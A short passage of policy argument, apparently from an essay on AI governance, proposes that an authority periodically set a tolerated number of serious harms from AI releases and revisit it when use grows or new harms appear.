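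Every few years, the authority could set the number of serious harms that people will tolerate and apply it to each release until the next review. It could review the number earlier if use grew sharply or a new kind of harm appeared. This would address the main practical objection, that no public panel could meet for every new model, because the number people will tolerate probably changes more slowly than the models do.
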